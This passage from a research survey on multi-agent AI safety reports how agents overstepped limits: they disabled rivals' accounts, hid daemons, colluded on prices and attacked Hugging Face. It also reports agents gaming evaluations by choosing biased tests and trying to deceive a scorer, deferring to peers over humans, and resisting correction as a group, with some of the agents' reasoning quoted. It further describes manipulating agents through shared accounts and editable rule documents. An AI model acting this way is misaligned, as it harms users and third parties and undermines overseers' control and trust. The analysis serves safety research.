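| Three agents that read the same report | 80% |
| Three agents that read three independent reports | 96% |

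One agent is right if the report and the reading are both right or both wrong, so its probability of being right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the three reports are independent, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. Three yeses give odds of about 23 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

When the agents share a report, the report's own error counts only once in the calculation. If the true answer is yes, all three say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.583. If it is no, the probability that all three say yes is 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.147. When all three say yes, the chance that they are correct is therefore 0.583 / (0.583 + 0.147), or 80%.

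Adding more agents cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because agents can correct each other's misreadings but not a mistake in the report itself. Agents built on the same model may also misread the report in the same way, which shrinks the gain from 74% to 80%. A coordinator that treats the three agents as independent would estimate a 4% error rate, but the actual rate would be 20%.

Bara found the same overconfidence in an experiment with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. Agents extracted information from synthetic documents, and a program combined their reports as if they were independent. With one report, the program's range of likely values contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same source, the range contained the true value only 26% of the time, because each report narrowed the range without correcting the source's error. The problem went away when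 the reports came from enough separate sources.

Comparing the wording of reports is a poor way to find shared sources. Agents can describe the same source in different words, and independent sources can lead to nearly identical reports. In Bara's tests, a program that grouped similar reports responded strongly to changes in wording but hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of real sources.

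A vote or a judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read a shared feed and accepted a rumour more than half the time, even under majority voting or when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. Such a record would also help human supervisors, who make the same mistake. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which people counted information from a common source twice.

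### Two agents that trusted the same account

In the live laboratory of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The researcher wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly recognised the email as an attempt to manipulate them and refused to cooperate.

The two agents then checked the claim by asking Andy on Discord, and he replied that he was still himself. But an impostor who controlled the account would have given the same answer. One agent remarked that the other had caught the attempt too and called this "good redundancy". Shapira and colleagues point out that both had relied on the account in question. If someone had stolen it, both agents would have been wrong and more confident than they had reason to be.

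Harmful instructions can also spread through files. In another case, someone got an agent to store a link to a document of rules that outsiders could edit. The agent later sent the link to a second agent without being asked. Whoever edited the document could then try to steer both agents.

Agents can also pass on useful warnings. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. After the agents read each other's activity summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request fitted a pattern of manipulation. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues could not find the new rule in Mira's memory files, so the correction may not have lasted. Mira also accepted Doug's interpretation after a short discussion, and it might have accepted a mistaken warning just as easily.

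### Four scouts and one liar

Anthropic's August 2026 study tested whether a model can learn that a source is unreliable. The model makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. It depends on four scouts, who each report on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the model that any of them might. The scouts' reports overlap, so a lie will eventually conflict with an honest report.

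The study compares the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Suppose two honest scouts report a speed of 60 on the north road, the liar reports 20, and the south road's true speed is 50. The average for the north road is about 47, so "trust everyone" picks the south road. "Learn who lies" uses only the honest reports and picks the north road.

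As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Across the scenarios, newer models closed more of the performance gap between trusting everyone and knowing the truth. However, the task leaves little time to learn, because a scout that lies in one round out of five tells only two or three lies in the whole run.

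The scouts follow a script, so this is a single-agent test of the listener. It still reveals a weakness that would matter in a group.

### Facts that only one agent knows

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and the facts that would correct it are spread among the agents. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has four equally important strengths, but each agent knows only one of them, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three strengths against one and prefers A, although B has more strengths overall.

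Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs per model. The agents discussed the options and then voted. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of runs with Mythos 5, compared with 17–36% with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

The lower scores are about what chance would produce, or worse. If a two-two tie counts as a failure, four agents that each tossed a coin would give the better option a majority in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. The decision itself was easy, since single agents scored almost perfectly. A developer who tested one agent with all the facts would not have seen the problem.

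An agent may never mention what it alone knows, or it may mention it and fail to change anyone's mind. Anthropic notes that human groups do both, but the vote counts don't show which was more common among the agents. Researchers could find out by checking whether the decisive facts appeared in each discussion. If agents mostly left them out, a simple remedy would be to have each agent list its facts before stating a preference.

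### Why more scepticism does not solve both problems

The listener should distrust the scout that disagrees with the others, but in the hidden profile, the hiring group should take seriously an agent with a fact nobody else has. Anthropic therefore argues that making models generally more sceptical would help with the scouts but worsen the hidden profile problem.

Suppose an agent accepts any lone claim with probability *t*. If the claim is a lie, it decides correctly with probability 1 − *t*, and if the claim is a decisive fact, with probability *t*. When lies and decisive facts are equally common, its average accuracy is

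(1 − *t* + *t*) / 2 = 50%

whatever the value of *t*. If lies are more common, a sceptical agent does better, but only by rejecting more of the true claims.

To do well at both, an agent has to tell the two situations apart. In the scout experiment, other scouts can see the same road and report something different. In the hiring example, the other agents don't know about the missing strength, so their silence is not evidence against it. An agent could distrust a source that others contradict from direct knowledge, while keeping an open mind about a claim that nobody else could check. This rule would not catch a liar who invents facts that only it could know, so the source's track record and interests matter too.

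Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so a model can avoid the trade-off. The trade-off applies to crude adjustments, such as adding "be sceptical of other agents" to a prompt.

### Faults in ordinary teamwork

Agents also mislead each other when none of them is lying and the task is not a specially designed puzzle. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had teams of 3 to 20 agents work together in an online role-playing game. The researchers read the messages of Gemini 3 Flash agents from 100 tasks and sorted 61 faults into six types.

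| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date or repeated information | 23 |
| Confusion about an agent's role, or a request to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Factual error, such as a wrong item or place | 9 |
| Announcing that a task was finished too early | 7 |
| Polite chatter with no useful content | 7 |
| Contradictory instructions or an unworkable plan | 5 |

In one case, an agent asked whether the wizard had the sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made. Factual errors and premature announcements, which directly give teammates false information, make up 16 of the 61 faults. With so few cases, the 15% share of factual errors would be compatible with a true share from about 8% to 26%, even if the faults were a random sample. All 61 faults come from one model in one game, and the count doesn't show how often a teammate believed a false message.

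Larger counts of errors will need care, because an agent may mention an error to correct it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automated judge that checked three agents planning a trip. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the mistake against the reporting agent.

Communication still helped in the game. Gemini 3 Flash teams completed 22.9% of tasks without messages, 52.0% with them, and 60.0% when one agent could see every message and coordinate the rest. The comparison is slightly uneven because 22.9% and 60.0% correspond to 8 and 21 tasks out of 35, which suggests that they come from a smaller task set that Shu and colleagues used elsewhere. Teams with messages but no coordinator completed 19 of those 35 tasks, so the coordinator's advantage may be two tasks.

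### When debate between agents helps

In a typical debate, agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. A fair test compares the debate with a vote among separate answers that uses the same number of model calls, because extra attempts can improve accuracy without any discussion.

*MADIAVE* (2025) compares debate with voting on a task in which GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that a listing did not state. When each method used ten calls, debate reached 87.9% accuracy and voting 86.7%, compared with 85.7% for a single answer. Debate's lead over voting was larger for home products, at 2.6 points.

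*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) finds a similarly small benefit. Debate among three agents improved on their initial majority vote by about one point for Qwen and Gemma models, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. But debate also made the agents more likely to fail together, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with the same number of rounds in which each agent reconsidered alone. A user who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability could therefore be worse off after a debate, even if the answers are slightly better on average.

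*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises two theories that help explain these results. Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. Choi and colleagues (2025) show that if agents revise their answers based only on how many others hold each one, and nothing favours the right answer, debate does not change their average accuracy.

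Discussion can make a group's vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose two of three agents are right, and each replaces its answer with one picked at random from the original three. On average, two-thirds of the answers are still right, but the chance that a majority vote is right falls from 100% to 74% (20 cases in 27). Debate can help only if correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. This is more likely when an argument is easier to check than to find, as with a step in a proof or a line of code that the agent can run.

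The agents also have to be able to use that advantage. In the logic problems of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, results depended much more on the model, and weaker models had trouble judging how good an argument was. Agents rarely overturned a wrong majority, but these reversals contributed most to the debates' accuracy.

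Debate can also help when agents divide the work. *L-MAD* (2026) finds that a single agent answering a legal question often settles on the main clause and misses an exception, while a group can find the exception or combine two articles of law. Most of the hidden-profile groups did not get this benefit, so dividing the material is useful only if the agents report what they find and the others take it into account.

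Disagreement that remains after debate can help identify wrong answers. In *L-MAD*, mid-tier models split their votes on about a quarter of questions. Split votes were right 48% of the time, compared with about 70% for unanimous votes. A person who reviewed only the split votes would see a little over a third of the wrong answers and miss the rest, which the agents had agreed on unanimously.

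## Conflict, collusion and congestion among agents

Agents that keep to their roles and have accurate information can still do damage as a group. Their instructions may conflict, they may profit together at someone else's expense, or they may all try to use the same resource at once. Anthropic tested all three situations in its August 2026 study, and an incident at OpenAI a month earlier had elements of each.

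### Three agents rewriting one program

In the conflict experiment, three copies of one model shared a machine, and each was told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

Agents running on every model soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The mistake is understandable, because an agent that finds its Rust version gone ten minutes after installing it cannot tell whether a rival attacked it or a colleague followed different orders. If it then sets up a program to reinstall the Rust version automatically, the agent working in Go loses its own version and has the same reason to suspect an attack. But the agents went well beyond protecting their work when they disabled each other's accounts,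 ran programs that kept shutting down their rivals' software, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

A run counted as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Truces usually began when agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in notes left with the shared program, and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." The daemon was a background program that the agent had hidden from the others.

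### Why greater capability did not bring restraint

The 98% figure for Mythos 5 describes only how the runs ended, so it does not show that the problem goes away as models improve. In some runs, agents on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 first won by force, then reversed what they had done and made a truce. In a real company, people might already have lost access to a working system by then. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner.

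Part of the reason may be that developers want agents that get past obstacles without asking for help, and in this experiment the obstacle was another agent. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. To hold back, an agent has to consider what the others are trying to do and be willing to leave its own task unfinished. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider the others' goals.

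A truce between agents can still leave a user badly served. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the best-performing program. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up the work their users had asked for. A company that owned all three agents might be content with this, but if each agent worked for a different customer, two customers would have lost out in a contest they never agreed to, with tests chosen to suit the winner.

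All three agents in each run were copies of the same Claude model, so the results don't show whether agents from different developers would make peace as easily. The agents also had enough control of the shared machine to lock each other out, and narrower permissions would prevent much of the sabotage whichever model was running. Telling the agents about each other at the start would show how much of the aggression came from misunderstanding and how much from the incompatible instructions.

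### Sellers that stop competing

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had agreed on price floors. Without a way to message each other, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

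*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game, with rules simple enough to show why sellers profit from matching prices. Three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, the seller with the lowest price makes the sale, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split the profit.

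If all three charge 16, each sale brings a profit of 6, or 2 for each seller. A seller who charges 15.99 takes the whole profit for one round, but the others can respond by dropping their prices to cost.

| Behaviour | Profit per seller over ten rounds | Price buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| All three match at 16 | 20 | 16 |
| One undercuts in round 1, then the others drop to cost | 5.99 for the one that undercut, 0 for the others | 15.99 once, then about 10 |
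| All three compete from the start | About 0 | About 10 |

With matching prices, buyers pay about 60 more over the ten rounds, which is what the three sellers gain together.

More generally, with *n* sellers, a price *p*, a cost *c* and *R* rounds left, a seller who keeps matching earns *R*(*p* − *c*)/*n*, while one who undercuts earns slightly less than *p* − *c*, once. Matching therefore pays as long as *R* is at least *n*. With three sellers, undercutting pays only in the last two rounds, but with eight it pays from the fourth round on. Larger groups should find it harder to keep prices up, though Anthropic doesn't report whether they did. If everyone knows when the game ends, the agreement can also break down earlier, because a seller who expects the others to undercut in round 9 has a reason to undercut in round 8.

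Sellers can collude without exchanging messages. Each only has to see the others' prices and expect them to respond to a cut, so taking away the private channel may make little difference. But matching prices don't prove collusion, since sellers in full competition would also end up at the same price, close to cost. The price level distinguishes the two cases. Anthropic doesn't report the prices the agents reached without a channel, the model used, or the number of games, so this part of the result is only suggestive.

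Huang and colleagues found collusion less often. They let the sellers exchange messages, never mentioned coordination in the prompts, and counted a game as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or above. One of five games was collusive with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt also recommended valuing long-term returns, and three of five when a patient, long-term personality was added to that advice. They suggest that the personality made collusion more likely, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. In total, four of the fifteen games were collusive, which shows that such behaviour can appear without instructions to coordinate, but fifteen games are too few to identify what causes it.

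### An alliance over cheap computing time

Huang and colleagues also report an alliance between two agents that shut out a third. Agents A, B and C shared one computer, which cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and earned $500 for completing the first. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

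In four of six runs, A used this power after its first stage, always to help C rather than B, which was already next in line. C often returned the favour. One of C's explanations was "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When the move was free, A and C tended to finish their jobs in the cheap period. B still had time to do its job afterwards but couldn't afford the higher rate.

Huang and colleagues treat this as harm to the whole system, but judging by their own numbers, it doesn't appear to be. If nobody jumps the queue, the three first stages take 18 of the 20 cheap hours. The second stage then costs $600 at the higher rate, and each agent has only $500, so nobody finishes. The alliance raised the number of finished jobs from zero to two, the most that 20 hours allow. When each move cost $80, the alliance broke up early and only A finished. B had reason to complain about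 the alliance, but more work was finished overall. A test for collusion therefore has to specify who is harmed and compare the result with what happens without cooperation.

### Training agents for a hostile market

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds there. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without either, and the behaviour disappeared.

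Removing a suspected cause is a better test than asking a model to explain itself. But Anthropic removed both kinds of training, so the result doesn't show which one was responsible, and other differences between the models may have contributed. An agent that handles someone's money needs some protection against dishonest partners, but at least in this case, training meant to provide it may have taught the model to be dishonest too. Anderson also worries that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold on to their goals more firmly and become harder to correct.

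### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can get in each other's way because they think alike, even when they are neither in conflict nor colluding. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of pairs therefore matched, about as many as if each agent had picked at random from three names. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. They could have asked each other for advice, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

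This matters more when the agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity for traffic. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent has a reason to send more requests. Suppose a system accepts ten requests a second, picked at random, and ten agents with long lists of jobs each send one request a second. Every request succeeds. If one agent starts sending 30 a second, about 77% of the accepted requests will be its own. Once all ten do the same, each is back to one accepted request a second, but the system has to reject 290 of every 300 requests.

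Quite different agents could also flood the queue, since each would gain by sending more requests. Similarity probably makes flooding happen sooner, because copies of a model tend to think of the same trick at the same time. The job-queue experiment doesn't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the incentive to send more requests. Repeating it with several developers' models would help, as would limiting how many requests each agent can send, which removes the advantage of flooding whatever the agents are like.

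Similarity also makes failures harder to notice in advance. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake. If the agents err independently, one or two will usually make it, and more than five rarely will. If they always make the same choice, there is a 95% chance that none makes the mistake and a 5% chance that all 30 do. The average number of mistakes is 1.5 either way, but a tester who ran the group of identical agents once would most likely see nothing wrong.

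Agents that act alike can break cooperation as well as create it. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if all do so. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward. Price agreements between copies of an agent could collapse in the same way.

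A shared forum might let agents agree on rules for using a resource, but Anthropic notes that this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. In a larger programming experiment, 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. Despite having a forum, the teams on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 completed few of the 876 and 980 changes they respectively proposed to the shared code, and abandoned many after they conflicted. The teams on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because the agents stayed out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high acceptance rate. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

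Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly than in these experiments, because they will have more varied histories and run on different models. But it still expects many agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models by running tens of thousands of agents at once, each on its own task and supposedly cut off from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies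 AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed the records of about 1,300 agents, including their reasoning.

An agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in a service that all the agents used to install software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

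The agents soon found a way to get the answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn more about the scorer there. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had, but they kept passing the false belief on to each other.

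The agents divided up the work and developed their own rules, using words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), heavy use by agents caused an outage of the shared service on 4 July, before the attack. During the attack, one agent complained that another was blocking its queue and had ignored requests to pause.

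### How the agents influenced each other

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI describes another agent that wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. A second agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging came from training in which agents work together on a shared task, and found that it became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Anderson adds that OpenAI thinks training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to one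 another.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might help the others learn about the scorer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had not expected this, and notes that agents often pressured each other into it. Many of the volunteers had less to lose than it seems, either because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway for having seen an answer obtained by cheating, or because they had little of their computing budget left.

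Agents sometimes influenced each other towards restraint. One agent asked the group for consent to email a researcher requesting access to some data. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. Others read the board and refused to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six records in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent alerted anyone.

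### Whether the group made its members worse

Anderson thinks the public evidence suggests that the group made the individual agents' failings worse, but he is cautious about how much. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The group therefore consisted mostly of agents that were stuck, which may have behaved worse than average even without the group's influence.

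Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. They may have joined because others were doing it, or because they could now do something they had wanted to do all along. Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Another agent had assigned 25 of the 100 to the attack, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Agents could have several reasons, so peer influence apparently played a part for a substantial minority, but most also had a motive connected with their own task.

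These counts are uncertain. The records were so long that the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to classify the reasons. They did not have time to check the results carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced it.

It is much clearer that the group made its members more capable. Agents used methods that others had discovered, and work continued after the agent that started it stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the results alone. A group can therefore be more dangerous than its members even if none of them becomes more willing to do harm.

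Anderson cites research with mixed results. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how bad ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce, though Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. The UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during separate test runs, so unauthorised cooperation isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

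OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that a model's tendency to break into shared systems during this test was more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in normal use would do the same.

Nobody has compared these agents with identical ones that had no message board. Researchers could give copies of a model the same impossible task in a secure environment. Some copies would see an empty board, some would see others cheating, and some would see that others had stopped and reported the problem. If the agents that saw cheating tried to break out more often than those with an empty board, without having learned new methods from the posts, the difference would measure peer influence separately from the group's greater capability.

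## How far tests of one agent predict what several will do

Shekkizhar and colleagues claim that single-agent tests cannot predict failures such as echoing. Huang and colleagues, who studied price collusion and the alliance over cheap computing time, similarly define emergent risks as failures that nobody can predict from any agent in isolation. Anderson argues that many safety properties, such as willingness to accept correction, do not carry over from individual agents to groups.

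"Cannot predict" could mean three different things here:

1. The scores that developers now collect for single agents say little about how agents will behave together.
2. No test in which the partner follows a fixed script could reveal these failures.
3. Nothing that anyone could measure on one agent would reveal them.

Experiments that tested both single agents and groups support the claim about existing scores well. Whether a script can help depends on what it does. The claim that no measurement of a single agent could work is too strong.

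### Measuring how an agent responds to its partner

In the invented example of two drifting agents, each agent keeps a fraction *a* of its own deviation and takes on a fraction *b* of its partner's each turn. Suppose two models both have *a* = 0.8, but *b* is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If a tester pairs each model with a scripted partner that never leaves its role, the results are identical, because both models lose a fifth of any deviation each turn. Yet two copies of the first model would settle down (0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9), while two copies of the second would drift further every turn (0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1).

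The tester can tell them apart by making the scripted partner stray by 0.5 for one turn. An agent that was exactly in role moves to 0.05 if *b* is 0.1 and to 0.15 if *b* is 0.3. The tester then knows both numbers, and so whether their sum exceeds 1, without letting two agents talk to each other.

A language model takes in text and produces text, with some randomness, so a tester who knew how each agent responds to every possible context, and how the tools and the connecting program work, could simulate any conversation between the agents. In practice, there are far too many contexts to try, and agents talking to each other produce some that a tester would not have thought of.

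Small measurement errors also matter. If a tester estimates *a* + *b* at 0.98, give or take 0.05, a deviation could shrink to 11% of its original size over 30 turns or grow to 2.4 times that size.

### Groups that favour one letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) compared individual choices with group outcomes in a naming game. Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly picked two copies at random, and each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a group.

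The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. In every case, the group eventually agreed on one letter. If the agents had no preferences, each letter should have won about equally often, but some won much more often than others. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown no detectable preference when they chose with an empty history. Ashery and colleagues conclude that groups can develop biases that their members lack, and that these biases are hard to deduce from isolated agents.

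An agent's first choice is a narrow test of its preferences. Ashery and colleagues recorded what a single Llama 3.1 agent chose after various histories of play, when its only options were Q and M. With an empty history, it showed almost no preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. After failing to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An agent with no preference between the letters would have chosen Q in the second case as often as it chose M in the first.

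A test of one agent can show the bias, as long as the tester supplies a history. Averaged over the eight most likely histories after two rounds, the agent chose M 56.3% of the time. In a group, this small lead makes M more likely to succeed, and agents repeat choices that succeed.

If the game uses two letters, a tester could in principle predict the whole game from one agent. Each past round can go four ways, so there are 1,365 possible histories of up to five rounds. The tester could present each history to the agent many times, record its choices, and use them to simulate a group of any size. With ten letters, there are ten billion histories of exactly five rounds, too many to test.

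Sometimes an individual agent's first choice is enough to predict what a group will do. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, individuals overwhelmingly picked A on their first turn, and groups settled on A too.

Agents' first choices poorly predicted how easily stubborn agents could change a group's habit. All four models initially chose about evenly between the letters Q and M. Yet in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents that had settled on the weaker letter, one agent that always played the other letter (about 2% of the group) could get the rest to switch. One Llama 2 group did not switch until 67% of its members were stubborn. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

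### The same tasks for one agent and for a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more realistic comparison. It compares how one agent and a team running on the same model handled 12 tasks. In ten of them, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client, such as one to raise a regional bank's profits. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. The bank task was based on a case in which Countrywide Financial faced a $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending.

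The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false articles tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, a model scored ethics by grading proposals against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. In the software tasks, the ethics score came from counting false articles and missed sepsis cases. Single agents refused more often, but this explains only about a fifth of their ethics lead in the consultancy tasks, which fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know the source also gave single agents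 higher scores, 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the transcripts. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all. Agents with broader jobs did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and left them out of later emails. Reviewers did not help much. In one news run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

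Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5. The table shows how much the newer model raised the ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gain for a single agent | Gain for a team |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| News recommendation | 0.21 | 0.21 |

This is some of the best evidence that single-agent scores can fail to predict how groups behave. On the consultancy tasks, a developer who tested only single agents would have seen almost no difference between the two models, although their teams' scores differed by half the scale. On the news task, the improvement from one model to the other was as large for teams as for single agents, but teams still scored 0.14 lower.

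However, a harder test of single agents might have shown a difference between the two models. In the sample that people also rated, the grading model gave single agents an average of 0.85 on the consultancy tasks, which left little room for higher scores.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because a team has more agents and each agent sees less of the problem. In the consultancy task of increasing sales of a painkiller, for example, a tester could ask one agent for only the financial projections and see whether it considers the effect on patients. If it doesn't, a single-agent test has found part of the failure. Testing whether agents drop a colleague who objects would require a second agent, or at least a script that plays one.

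Some harmful tasks can be divided into pieces that give the agents carrying them out no reason to object. Anderson describes how the attackers known as GTG-1002 had Claude break their work into harmless-looking pieces and then had other Claude agents carry them out. An agent can complete such a piece without doing anything wrong by its own standards, so testing it on that piece would reveal no fault. To detect the problem, a test has to cover the agent that divides the work or the combined result.

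The gap between teams and single agents varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Across 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 Claude agents, the way the team was organised made little difference to the gap. A result from one team may therefore be a reasonable guide to other teams on the same model, even if a result from one agent is not.

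### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that two agents can each be corrigible alone but refuse to wait for a person when they act together.

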